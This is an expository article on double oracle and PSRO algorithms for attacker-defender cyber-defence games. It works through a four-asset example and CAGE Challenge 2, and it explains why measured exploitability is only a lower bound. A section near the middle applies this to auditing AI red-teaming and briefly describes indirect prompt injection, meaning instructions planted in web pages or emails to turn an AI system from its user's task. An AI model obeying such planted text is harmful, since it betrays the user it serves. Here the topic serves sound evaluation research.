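# Double oracle and PSRO in attacker-defender cyber games, and as an audit of AI red-teaming

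## Attackers, defenders and equilibrium

Double oracle and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are algorithms for approximating an equilibrium of a game that is too large to write down. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. Both algorithms start with a few strategies per player and repeatedly add a strong reply to the opponent's current plan. Computer security researchers use them to study contests between a network's defender and an intruder. A similar contest arises when an AI developer attacks its own model, repairs the failures and attacks again. A game with four assets can illustrate most of the ideas behind both uses.

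### A game with four assets

A defender owns four assets, A, B, C and D, worth 6, 4, 2 and 1, and can guard only one. An attacker strikes one asset without knowing which is guarded. The attacker gains the asset's worth if it is unguarded and nothing otherwise. A player's payoff is what that player receives from an outcome. The table gives the attacker's payoff for all sixteen combinations of guarded and attacked assets.

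| Defender guards | Strike on A | Strike on B | Strike on C | Strike on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, the two payoffs add up to zero in every cell, and the game is zero-sum.

No fixed choice is stable. A defender who always guards A loses 4 because the attacker switches to B, and one who always guards B loses 6 because the attacker switches to A. Both players therefore do better by randomising. A mixture is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and the payoff from a pair of mixtures is the average over many plays. A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against a given mixture played by the opponent.

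The defender guards A with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. A strike on A then earns 6(1 − *p*) on average, and a strike on B earns 4*p*. If one target earned more, the attacker would always strike it, so the defender makes the two equal. This gives *p* = 0.6, and either strike earns 2.4. C and D are never guarded, but a strike there earns only 2 or 1, so guarding them would waste the guard. The same method gives the attacker's mixture. If the attacker strikes A with probability *q* and B otherwise, the defender loses 4(1 − *q*) on average when guarding A and 6*q* when guarding B. These are equal at *q* = 0.4, where both are 2.4. Moving the guard to C or D would double the loss to 4.8.

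The two mixtures, 0.6 and 0.4 for the defender and 0.4 and 0.6 for the attacker, form a Nash equilibrium because each is a best response to the other. Neither player gains by switching alone. The attacker strikes the less valuable asset more often because its probabilities have to leave the defender with no reason to move the guard.

The figure of 2.4 is the value of the game. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the value of a two-player zero-sum game is a payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the other player does. A defender who keeps to 0.6 and 0.4 loses at most 2.4 on average, even to an attacker who has studied the defender's habits for months. The defender does worse by following the natural rule of thumb of guarding assets in proportion to their worth, because A then has a guard only 6 times in 13, and an attacker who always strikes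 it earns about 3.2 on average.

### When the players value things differently

Attackers and defenders seldom value outcomes as exact opposites. In CyGym, a network simulator built for game-theoretic analysis (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025), the defender's countermeasures can interrupt useful work, and the attacker does not gain what the defender loses this way. Such a game is general-sum, meaning that the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant.

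A small change to the example shows the effect. Suppose A holds customer records that the attacker can sell for 6 but whose theft costs the defender 12. In equilibrium, the defender still guards A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, because only the attacker's payoffs determine that mixture. The attacker now strikes A with probability 0.25, and the defender loses 3 on average. An attacker who always strikes A would still earn the equilibrium average of 2.4, but the defender's average loss would rise to 4.8. A more cautious defender could guard A with probability 0.75 and B otherwise, which keeps the average loss at 3 against any attacker.

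This qualifies a common argument for equilibrium defences. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, recommend deploying the defender's equilibrium strategy because no attacker can exploit it by more than a known amount. In a general-sum game, that amount limits the attacker's extra gain, but the defender's extra loss can be larger, as it is here. General-sum games can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, so finding one does not establish the game's value to either side.

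The "known amount" is exploitability, which is how much a player could gain by switching to a best response. If both players in the earlier zero-sum game choose between A and B by tossing a coin, the attacker earns 2.5 on average. Against a coin-tossing opponent, the attacker could earn 3 by always striking A, and the defender could concede only 2 by always guarding A, so each could gain 0.5 by switching. Lanier and colleagues take the larger of the two gains, which here is 0.5, while other papers add them and would report 1. Bighashdel and colleagues give both conventions, noting that the sum, also known as NashConv, is often called exploitability in zero-sum games, while the larger gain matches the textbook notion of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching. Both measures are zero only at an equilibrium, but a reported figure is hard to interpret without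 knowing which measure was used.

Both measures require a best response, which nobody can compute exactly in a large game. A search that finds only a fairly good response gives a lower bound on exploitability, so a weak search for attacks makes a defence look better than it is.

### Intrusions that unfold over time

In the four-asset game, each side moves once. A real intrusion takes many steps, the defender responds along the way, and neither side sees the whole network. Game theorists call a game with these features sequential and partially observed.

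CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge 2 is a convenient example. Its *Call for Submissions* (2022) invited researchers to write automated defenders for a small simulated network that supports a factory. The call came from a working group of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) describes a network of 13 machines in three subnets. The first subnet has five user machines, the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's machine, and the third has three operational hosts and the operational server that the factory depends on. Le and Stadler (2025) count 11 machines in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* because their model has only four user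 machines and omits the defender's own.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, by the organisers Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), describes the rules. The attacker begins with full control ("root access") of one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from that machine. To spread, the attacker has to discover the machines on a subnet, identify the services a machine runs, exploit a vulnerability in one of those services and then escalate to root access. Once it has root access on the operational server, it can disrupt the service there.

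At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. Two of them, waiting and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other eleven kinds of action each target one of the 13 machines: a close inspection, eight sorts of decoy service, removal of malware, and full restoration. Removal fails once the attacker has root access. Restoration still works then, but the defender loses a point for using it.

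The defender's score starts at zero and can only fall. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for every user machine the attacker controls beyond the first, 1 point for every server the attacker controls, and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Restoring a machine also carries a penalty, but it prevents further losses. The losses prevented match the penalty after about one step for a server and ten steps for a user machine, or sooner if the attacker was about to use that user machine to reach a server.

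The defender often cannot tell which of these is the case. At each step it sees the network as a string of 52 bits, four for each machine, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). It sees neither the attacker's actions nor how far the attacker has got. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) derives a formal model from the challenge's source code. In that model, ordinary clients also affect the network activity that the defender observes, so a suspicious signal may have an innocent cause. The defender has to base its choice on everything it has seen and done so far. Le and Stadler put the number of possible network states on the order of 10<sup>39</sup>.

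Attackers also lack some information. In CyGym, the defender knows how each of its devices is configured but has to look for compromises. The attacker knows which devices it controls but has to scout to learn the configurations. Only the attacker knows which zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the defender) it can use.

CAGE Challenge 2, as released, is not quite a game, because its attackers are fixed scripts. The B-line script is given the network layout in advance and heads straight for the operational server. The Meander script is not given the layout and tries to take over every machine in a subnet before moving on. A third script does nothing, to test whether a defender can recognise when there is no attack. Much of the research on the challenge treats the attacker as part of the environment, as *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026)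 still does.

In the organisers' own results, the better defender depends on the attacker. Over episodes of 100 steps, the entry listed as Agent 11 lost about 16 points against B-line and about 30 against Meander, while Agent 13 lost about 30 against B-line and about 22 against Meander. A real attacker can choose a method after probing the defence, and an equilibrium is meant to account for that choice.

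### Why nobody can list the policies

Listing four strategies per side was enough to find an equilibrium of the four-asset game. In a sequential game, a strategy is a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) for everything the player may have observed. A player with *A* actions in each of *I* distinguishable situations has *A<sup>I</sup>* deterministic policies, according to *Computing Strong Game-Theoretic Strategies in Jotto* (2011), a paper on a word-guessing game.

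The number of policies grows quickly because its exponent, the number of situations the defender can face, itself grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Suppose the defender of the four assets plays two rounds and hears either an alarm or silence in between. A policy must name an asset to guard first, one to guard after an alarm and one to guard after silence, which makes 4³ = 64 policies. (The policy fixes the defender's earlier moves, so situations differ only in their alarms.) With three rounds there are seven situations and 16,384 policies. With ten rounds the number of policies has more than 600 digits. In CAGE Challenge 2 the shortest episodes last 30 steps. Even if the defender, which has 145 actions, received one bit per step instead of 52, the number of policies would have over two billion digits.

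These games have too many policies to list in a payoff table, and even one entry takes many simulator runs to estimate. As Lanier and colleagues point out, no formula gives the payoff of a pair of policies, so an analyst has to simulate the pair repeatedly and average the results. Double oracle and PSRO avoid building the full table by keeping a small pool of policies for each player. They solve the restricted game, in which each player may use only the policies in its pool, and then look outside the pools for best responses to add. In PSRO, the new policies usually come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a reward.

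### From networks to red-teaming

Double oracle can also test automated defenders. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) use it to evaluate defenders against attackers that learn to beat them. They call the assurance of such defenders an open challenge.

Developers of AI models have a comparable problem. Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its developer or an auditor in order to find its failures. Testers often summarise the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that it is an often highly imperfect stand-in for the standard the tester really cares about. One important kind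 of attack is prompt injection: instructions planted in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to turn it from its user's task. (The attack taxonomy of NIST, the US standards institute, as the OECD summarises it, covers both direct and indirect prompt injection. The planted kind is indirect.)

The second update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection had been declining. This may be because models have become harder to attack, or because testers were using attacks to which developers had already adapted. A success rate is only meaningful relative to a particular set of attacks, just as Agent 11's score meant little unless one knew which script it was facing.

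In game terms, a developer who repeatedly red-teams a deployed model builds up a pool of attacks and a pool of defences, where each defence is a version of the model with its safeguards. The developer knows the payoffs for some attack-defence pairs, but has only rough estimates or none for the rest. An auditor could hold the current defence fixed, search for a new best response to it, and measure how much that attack gains over the ones already in the pool. The question is what the auditor could then conclude about the developer's testing, especially if the search finds nothing.

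## The double oracle algorithm

Double oracle began as a way to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that has to cross a mapped building while an adversary watches through sensors the robot cannot detect. The goal is a short route that keeps the robot out of view. The robot's strategies are paths, and the adversary's are sensor placements. Two sensors and 100 possible locations allow 4,950 placements, and the number of paths is far larger.

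Each player's problem is easy once the other's mixture is fixed. Given the probability of every sensor placement, the robot can compute the expected cost of crossing each spot on the map. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the best path without listing the others. McMahan and colleagues call a procedure that finds a best response an oracle. Their first algorithm, which adapted a 1962 method for breaking up large linear programs called Benders' decomposition, had an oracle only for the robot and still needed the full list of sensor placements. Double oracle has an oracle for each player and builds both pools gradually.

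### The loop

The algorithm starts with at least one strategy in each pool and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, which gives each player a mixture over its pool. In a zero-sum game, linear programming does this quickly.
2. Ask each player's oracle for a best response to the opponent's mixture. The oracle searches all of the player's strategies, including those outside the pool.
3. If neither best response earns more than the player's current mixture, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the pools and go back to step 1.

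The four-asset game from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the defender's pool starts with only "guard C" and the attacker's with only "strike C". The bounds and the second-to-last column are explained below.

| Round | Guards in pool | Strikes in pool | Restricted value | Bounds on true value | Exploitability (sum of gains) | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
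| 1 | C | C | 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 | strike A |
| 2 | C | C, A | 6 | 0 to 6 | 6 | guard A |
| 3 | C, A | C, A | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 2.5 | strike B |
| 4 | C, A | C, A, B | 4 | 0 to 4 | 4 | guard B |
| 5 | C, A, B | C, A, B | 2.4 | 2.4 to 2.4 | 0 | nothing |

In round 1 the attacker strikes C, the only guarded asset, and earns nothing. Its best response is to strike A, which earns 6. In round 2 the defender adds a guard on A. In round 3 both players can choose between A and C, and the defender guards A with probability 0.75. B is still unguarded, so the attacker adds a strike on B, and in round 4 it strikes B every time because the defender cannot yet guard it. Once the defender adds that guard, the restricted game has the same equilibrium as the full game, with the value of 2.4 found earlier. Both players still have C in their pools but choose it with probability zero. D never enters either pool,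 because a strike on D never earns more than 1 and guarding it only helps against an attacker who strikes it.

Double oracle saves very little here because each player has only four strategies, and an oracle can check them all. The method is useful when an oracle can find the best response without listing every strategy, as the shortest-path algorithm does.

### What the restricted value is worth

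The restricted value went 0, 6, 1.5, 4, 2.4. It rises when the attacker's pool grows and falls when the defender's does, so before the loop stops it mostly reflects which player last received a new strategy. Reporting an expected loss of 1.5 after round 3 would badly underestimate the risk, since an attacker who thought of striking B would earn 4.

The best responses are much more informative. In round 3 the defender's mixture loses at most 4, whatever the attacker does, so the true value cannot be above 4. The attacker's mixture, which strikes A with probability 0.25 and C with probability 0.75, earns at least 1.5 against any guard, so the true value cannot be below 1.5. In general, let *U*(*d*, *a*) be the average loss when the defender plays *d* and the attacker plays *a*, and let *x* and *y* be the defender's and attacker's current mixtures. The value *v* of a zero-sum game then satisfies

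min<sub>*d*</sub> *U*(*d*, *y*) ≤ *v* ≤ max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*x*, *a*),

where the minimum and maximum run over all strategies in the full game. The distance between the two bounds is exactly the exploitability of the pair of mixtures, counted as the sum of the two players' gains. In round 4 the lower bound drops back to 0, because an attacker who always strikes B earns nothing against a guard on B. The earlier bound is still valid, though, so the analyst can keep the best bound found so far on each side, which here is 1.5 to 4.

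*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) splits exploitability into two parts. One part comes from playing badly with the strategies already in the pools, and the other, the discovery gap, comes from good strategies missing from the pools. In round 3 both players already play the restricted game perfectly, so the whole 2.5 is discovery gap, and more computation on the same payoff table would not reduce it.

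The bounds also give a sensible way to report a run that ends early. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves series of related inspection games, in which a defender inspects three targets and an attacker strikes three. With 40 targets, each player has 9,880 strategies. A model trained on games solved earlier proposes the starting pools. The algorithm accepts a result only if the distance between the bounds is below a set tolerance, so a bad proposal can waste time but cannot cause it to accept a wrong answer. If a run uses up its budget first and no fallback solver is available, it is reported as uncertified.

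### Why the loop ends

Suppose the full game has *m* defender strategies and *n* attacker strategies. Each player's mixture is already a best response among the strategies in its pool, so any better strategy the oracle finds must come from outside the pool. Every round that does not end the loop therefore adds at least one new strategy. If each player starts with one strategy, this can happen at most *m* + *n* − 2 times, so the loop must end. When it does, no strategy in the full game would improve either player's payoff, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium.

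In the four-asset game, the limit is six additions, and the run above used four. In the ten-round version of that game, the number of policies has more than 600 digits, so the limit is useless in practice.

The proof requires exact payoffs, exact solutions of the restricted games and exact oracles. If the attacker's oracle had missed B in round 3, the loop would have stopped there and wrongly returned 1.5 as the value of the game. The proof also holds for general-sum games, so the stopping rule still identifies an equilibrium in them. The bounds apply only to zero-sum games, because a general-sum game has no single value to bound.

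### How soon it ends

Double oracle finished quickly in the original experiments. McMahan and colleagues tested it on seven versions of their problem, using a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, and it needed between 14 and 47 iterations. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, it took 18 seconds. Solving the whole game as one linear program took almost two and a half hours, partly because the computer was running out of memory.

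The usual explanation is that equilibria tend to have small support, meaning they give positive probability to only a few strategies. In one of the laser-tag problems, the adversary put 99% of its probability on four of the 32 possible sensor placements. The algorithm can find an exact equilibrium only if the pools contain every strategy in that equilibrium's support, but they can leave out most of the rest. For example, a robot never needs to consider a path with a loop.

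How reliable this is depends on the game. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium, where one player has far more strategies than the other, neither player's support is larger than the smaller player's number of strategies. If the defender has ten strategies, the attacker's equilibrium mixture uses at most ten, even if the attacker has a billion available. But the paper also cites a result that in random symmetric games the support contains about half of all strategies on average. If the number of strategies has 600 digits, half of them is still too many to list. When the support is that large, double oracle solves something close to the full game and has no advantage over linear programming.

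A small support does not guarantee that the algorithm finishes quickly either. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a simple game. Two players each write down a number in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing what the other writes. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to write the largest possible number, so each player's support is a single strategy.

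Double oracle nevertheless converges very slowly. If the largest number the opponent might play is 57, the best response is never above 58, because 58 has a chance of the double win and anything higher does not. The largest number in the pools can therefore rise by at most one per iteration. With *k* binary digits there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> numbers, and from a random start the expected number of iterations grows in proportion to 2<sup>*k*</sup>. With 20 digits, double oracle needs at least about 350,000 iterations on average. The growth is still exponential even if a rough approximation is enough.

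In this game, the best response and the restricted equilibrium are unique in every iteration, so better tie-breaking cannot help. Zhang and Sandholm also give exponential bounds for games in which both players see everything, and for games whose possible histories form a tree. Those bounds assume the worst possible tie-breaking, except in one game where only finding an exact equilibrium takes exponentially long. Whether better tie-breaking would prevent the exponential slowdown is still an open question. Intrusion games are partially observed, like the number-writing game, so they belong to the class with the worse bound. But we can infer little about any particular network from that bound, and Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of iterations in practice, even in enormous games.

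Some variants guarantee a rate of convergence. Online double oracle updates its mixtures a little in every round instead of solving each restricted game from scratch. Its exploitability shrinks at least as fast as √(*k* ln *k* / *T*), up to a constant, where *T* is the number of rounds and *k* is the size of the larger pool at the end. The virtual double oracle of Wang and colleagues improves this to √(*k* / *T*), but only for the part of exploitability that lies within the pools, and only under a condition on how strongly new strategies disrupt the mixture. Both guarantees are consistent with the exponential bounds because *k* can grow to the size of the full game.

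### When more iterations make things worse

Double oracle rarely runs to convergence on large games, so the quality of its intermediate mixtures matters. In the four-asset run, exploitability rose from 2.5 in round 3 to 4 in round 4. The attacker had added a useful strategy and played it with probability 1, because the restricted game contained no defender strategy that guarded B.

Both players can become more exploitable at the same time. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies per player. The second strategy beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and all other pairings are draws. If both players start with the first strategy, each can gain 1 by switching to the second, so exploitability is 2. Double oracle adds the second strategy, and both players switch to it entirely. Each can then gain 2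 by switching to the third, so exploitability doubles to 4. In a version with nine strategies, exploitability rises in every iteration except the last. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) likewise states that PSRO's exploitability "may increase arbitrarily" before convergence.

McAleer and colleagues propose a remedy called anytime double oracle. It chooses each player's mixture to maximize the worst-case payoff against all the opponent's strategies in the full game, not just those in the opponent's pool. Adding strategies to a pool can't worsen the best worst-case result available from it, so exploitability never rises. In the three-strategy example, each player now plays the first strategy with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3.

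On the four assets, the anytime version can go through the same pools as double oracle, but its exploitability is 6, 4.5, 2.5, 1.6 and 0, compared with 6, 6, 2.5, 4 and 0 for double oracle. The difference in round 4 comes from the attacker, which now strikes A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 instead of always striking B. This guarantees it 2.4 against any guard.

In that round, guarding A and guarding B are equally good responses to the attacker's new mixture, and A is already in the defender's pool. If the oracle returned A, the pools would stop growing and exploitability would stay at 1.6. The anytime version therefore has to choose a best response that isn't already in the pool whenever one exists, which McAleer and colleagues expect to be difficult when the responses are learned. It can still take a very large number of iterations.

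It also takes a lot of computation, because each iteration requires solving a game in which one player keeps its full set of strategies. Anytime PSRO approximates the solution by training a single opponent policy while repeatedly adjusting the mixture against it. This gives up the strict guarantee, although exploitability rarely rose in the experiments. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea and trains several policies in parallel. Its method learns the mixtures during training, so it does not need to simulate a payoff table. The paper reports a 50-fold speed-up on two small poker games, with about the same exploitability.

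### Choosing what to add

Anytime methods choose better mixtures from a given pool. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the right strategies are being added to the pool. They consider every method that, like double oracle, chooses its target (the mixture to which the oracle responds) from the restricted game's payoffs alone. For any such method and any number *N*, they construct a zero-sum game with *N* strategies in which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. Some of these games have equilibria with tiny support, and a method with access to the full game could solve them in a few iterations. The restricted game's payoffs do not contain the information needed to tell which new strategy would be useful.

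Their algorithm, Global PSRO, therefore tests several candidates before adding one. It trains a response to the usual target and to each of several random mixtures over the pool. It then estimates what the pool's population exploitability would be with each candidate added. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture over the pool can achieve. (For the four-asset pools, these are the anytime figures above, halved because the paper averages the two players' gains.) Global PSRO keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate and the opposing policy it trained while making that estimate.

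With exact oracles, the approach is still guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in finitely many iterations, as double oracle is. Zhang and colleagues have no useful bound on the number of iterations for games in general. For the games they built to defeat other rules, they show that if the equilibrium has a support of one, the expected number of iterations approaches four or fewer as the number of candidates grows.

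The experiments used learned policies and gave every method the same amount of simulated play. In the 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, Global PSRO reached a population exploitability of about 0.05. Standard PSRO and Anytime PSRO both finished at about 0.19, and the best of the other methods finished at 0.13. These figures are estimates, because an exact calculation would take too much computation in a game of that size. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, targeting the restricted equilibrium did as well or slightly better, because the pools soon cover most of the game.

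All of this applies to two-player zero-sum games. Many models of network defence are general-sum, where population exploitability is harder to compute, and Zhang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

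## PSRO and learned best responses in sequential games

Researchers have adapted double oracle to sequential games in two ways. One builds the restricted game from individual moves instead of whole policies, so a small restricted game can cover many policies. The other, PSRO, keeps whole policies as its strategies but finds responses by reinforcement learning, so the responses are approximate.

### Working inside the game tree

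*An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) works with sequences of a player's own moves. In the two-round version of the four-asset game, "guard A, hear silence, guard B" is one sequence. The defender has 36 sequences in that game, not many fewer than its 64 policies. In the ten-round version, it has about 614 million sequences, a tiny fraction of the number of policies.

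A player can still randomise by giving each sequence a weight, the probability of making all the moves in that sequence if the corresponding signals occur. If the defender guards A first with probability 0.6, the weights of the possible continuations after an alarm must add up to 0.6, and so must those after silence. The expected payoff is linear in each player's weights, so linear programming can find an equilibrium. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that this takes polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games if the players forget nothing. But the time is polynomial in the size of the game tree, which grows exponentially with the number of moves.

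The sequence-form double oracle of Bošanský and colleagues starts with a few permitted sequences of moves, solves that restricted game, and searches the full game for better sequences to add. It must also keep the two players' sequences compatible, since one player's moves can lead to a position where the other has no permitted reply. When neither player can improve, the result is an exact equilibrium of the full zero-sum game. The experiments covered a border patrol game, a simplified poker and a form of noughts and crosses with hidden moves. The algorithm needed only a fraction of the sequences and much less memory than solving the whole game, but it saved a lot of time only when the equilibrium had small support.

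*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps a pool of whole policies but lets the player switch between them during the game. At each decision point (everything the player has seen and done so far), the player may take any action that at least one policy in the pool would take there. Two policies that disagree at ten decision points can therefore be combined into 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 policies. In PSRO, the player picks one policy before the game starts and keeps to it, so the same two policies give only two strategies.

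In a small example, player 1 chooses one of two tables, both players see the choice, and they play one round of rock-paper-scissors there. A policy for player 2 specifies a throw for each table, so there are nine policies. Player 2 can play an equilibrium strategy with only three of them, choosing with equal probability between rock at both tables, paper at both, and scissors at both. Even with exact best responses, PSRO added all nine in 122 of 150 runs. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of tables, while the number of iterations XDO needs does not grow.

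In any game, every iteration of XDO except the last adds a new action at some decision point, so the number of iterations is at most the number of decision points, counting the game's endings as decision points. But Bighashdel and colleagues point out that one new action can add many policies at once, which means an XDO iteration implicitly takes more simulation than a double oracle iteration.

For network defence, even the number of decision points is far too large. Suppose again that the defender in CAGE Challenge 2 received one bit per step instead of 52. With 145 actions to choose from, it could face more than 10<sup>71</sup> decision points at step 30 alone. A neural version of XDO avoids storing the tree by letting the player choose, at each step, which policy from the pool to use for the next move. It learns both the policies and how to choose between them, so McAleer and colleagues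 warn that the convergence guarantees may not apply.

### The PSRO loop

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PSRO as a generalisation of double oracle. It stores a pool of policies for each player, usually as neural networks, together with a payoff table. Each pool starts with a single policy that acts at random. Every iteration then has four steps:

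1. Fill the gaps in the payoff table by simulation. If both pools have just grown from *K* to *K* + 1 policies, there are 2*K* + 1 new pairs to simulate. With 20 policies per player and 1,000 simulated games per pair, the full table takes 400,000 games.
2. Compute a mixture for each player from the table. The procedure that does this is the meta-solver. If it looks for an equilibrium, this step is quick in a two-player zero-sum game but can be hard in a general-sum one.
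3. Train a response for each player. At the start of each training game, the program draws one opponent policy from the mixture and keeps it fixed until the game ends. The opponent is then simply part of the environment, like the scripted attackers in CAGE Challenge 2, and any standard reinforcement learning method will do. This step can take a long time, and a learner that starts from scratch may have to relearn basic skills in every iteration.
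4. Add the new policies to the pools. Stop if the computing budget has run out or if the responses gained less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The mixture in step 3 keeps a policy from adapting too closely to a single opponent. Lanctot and colleagues measured this problem in a laser-tag game by training pairs of agents together, then re-pairing agents from runs that differed only in their random seed. The re-paired agents scored 34% less than the pairs that had trained together on one small map, and 72% less on the worst map. A parallel version of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%.

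In theory, according to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with equilibrium mixtures keeps double oracle's guarantee of eventually reaching an equilibrium in any finite game, provided that training always has some chance of finding a better response when one exists. This can take a very long time, since Zhang and Sandholm's exponential worst cases arise even with exact responses. There is also no general way to check that a neural network's training meets the condition.

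In practice, PSRO can stop improving well before it reaches an equilibrium. In Leduc poker, a simplified poker with six cards, its exploitability fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average policy at each decision point, ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suspect that PSRO did worse because it mixes only over whole policies, which makes it hard to get the probabilities right late in a hand. But PSRO did better against weak fixed opponents, probably because it had trained specifically to exploit flaws.

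### Choosing the mixture to train against

PSRO reduces to several older methods, depending on the meta-solver. If the meta-solver puts all the probability on the opponent's latest policy, each player responds only to that policy. If it gives every policy equal probability, PSRO becomes fictitious play, a classical method that responds to the average of everything the opponent has tried. This version doesn't need a payoff table to choose its training mixture. If the meta-solver uses equilibrium probabilities, PSRO becomes double oracle.

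Equilibrium mixtures often give most policies in the pool zero probability, so a learner trained against one never meets those policies and may do badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed projected replicator dynamics, which shifts probability towards policies that do better than average but keeps every policy at or above a set minimum. Another option, α-Rank, weights policies by how often they would appear in the long run if players kept switching to better ones.

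Zhang and colleagues included these choices when they compared methods on 13-card Goofspiel, giving each one 153.6 million steps of simulated play. The table shows estimated population exploitability (lower is better). The last two columns add techniques described below.

| Meta-solver | Standard PSRO | With a diversity bonus | With one shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.193 | 0.211 | 0.142 |
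| α-Rank | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.132 |
| Uniform | 0.230 | 0.149 | 0.170 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 | 0.334 |

Projected replicator dynamics did worst in every column, but in the original Leduc poker experiments, a version of it did better than the two alternatives Lanctot and colleagues tried. The difference between the equilibrium and α-Rank results for standard PSRO is smaller than the reported variation across runs. These results give little basis for recommending one meta-solver for every game.

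An analyst can train against one mixture and report another, for example by training against uniform mixtures and then computing an equilibrium of the finished payoff table. Bighashdel and colleagues describe an argument by Wang and Wellman that comparisons of methods should separate the two. Otherwise a method may look bad because of the mixture its meta-solver chose, even though its pool contains the strategies needed for a good one.

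### Why measured exploitability is a lower bound

PSRO can measure exploitability only with the responses that training found. Let *x* and *y* again be the defender's and attacker's mixtures, and *U* the defender's average loss. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's true gain from switching is

max<sub>*a*</sub> *U*(*x*, *a*) − *U*(*x*, *y*).

If training produces the policy *â*, the measured gain is *U*(*x*, *â*) − *U*(*x*, *y*). This can't be larger than the true gain, because *â* is one of the policies over which the maximum runs. The same holds for the defender, so the measured exploitability is a lower bound whether one adds the two gains or takes the larger. (Payoffs estimated from a finite number of games add sampling error, which can push the figure in either direction.)

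If the attacker's oracle misses B in round 3 of the four-asset run, the loop stops too early and the lower bound on exploitability is misleading. Strikes on A and C each earn 1.5, which the attacker already gets, and a strike on D earns 1. The defender has no better response either, so the loop reports an exploitability of 0. But a strike on B would earn 4, so the true exploitability is 2.5.

The bounds on the game's value fail too, because both would be 1.5, below the true value. The error also affects what the algorithm learns, because the defender never gets a reason to add a guard at B if no attacker in the pool strikes it.

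If the analyst knew that the oracle always came within ε of the best possible payoff, the true gain would be at most the measured gain plus ε. In this example, ε would have to be at least 2.5. Reinforcement learning normally provides no such guarantee, even when the training curve has flattened, because the learner may have settled on the best attack it tried without trying a better one.

A response that gains 2.5 proves that the defence has a weakness of at least that size, however the analyst found it, but a search that gains nothing may reflect either a strong defence or a weak search. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for the second outcome, meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

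Choosing between defences by their measured exploitability makes this problem worse, because the lowest figure may belong to the defence that the responder handled worst. Global PSRO faces this problem when it compares candidate policies. Sometimes the estimated population exploitability falls even though the new policy has almost no probability in the mixture, so the likely cause is a weak responder rather than a better policy. Zhang and colleagues test that responder against the old mixture and raise the candidate's estimated exploitability if the responder does worse there than the previous one did. Removing this correction made the results worse in their experiments.

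### Stronger and more varied responders

Longer training can find a better response and so raise the lower bound, but the analyst still doesn't know how far the bound is from the true value. Reusing earlier work can reduce the computation needed for training. Some variants train many responses in parallel and start each from an existing one. NeuPL, which Zhang and colleagues include in their comparison, represents the whole pool with one shared network. In the Goofspiel table, sharing a network improved the results for all four meta-solvers. However, responses that reuse so much of the same training may have the same blind spots.

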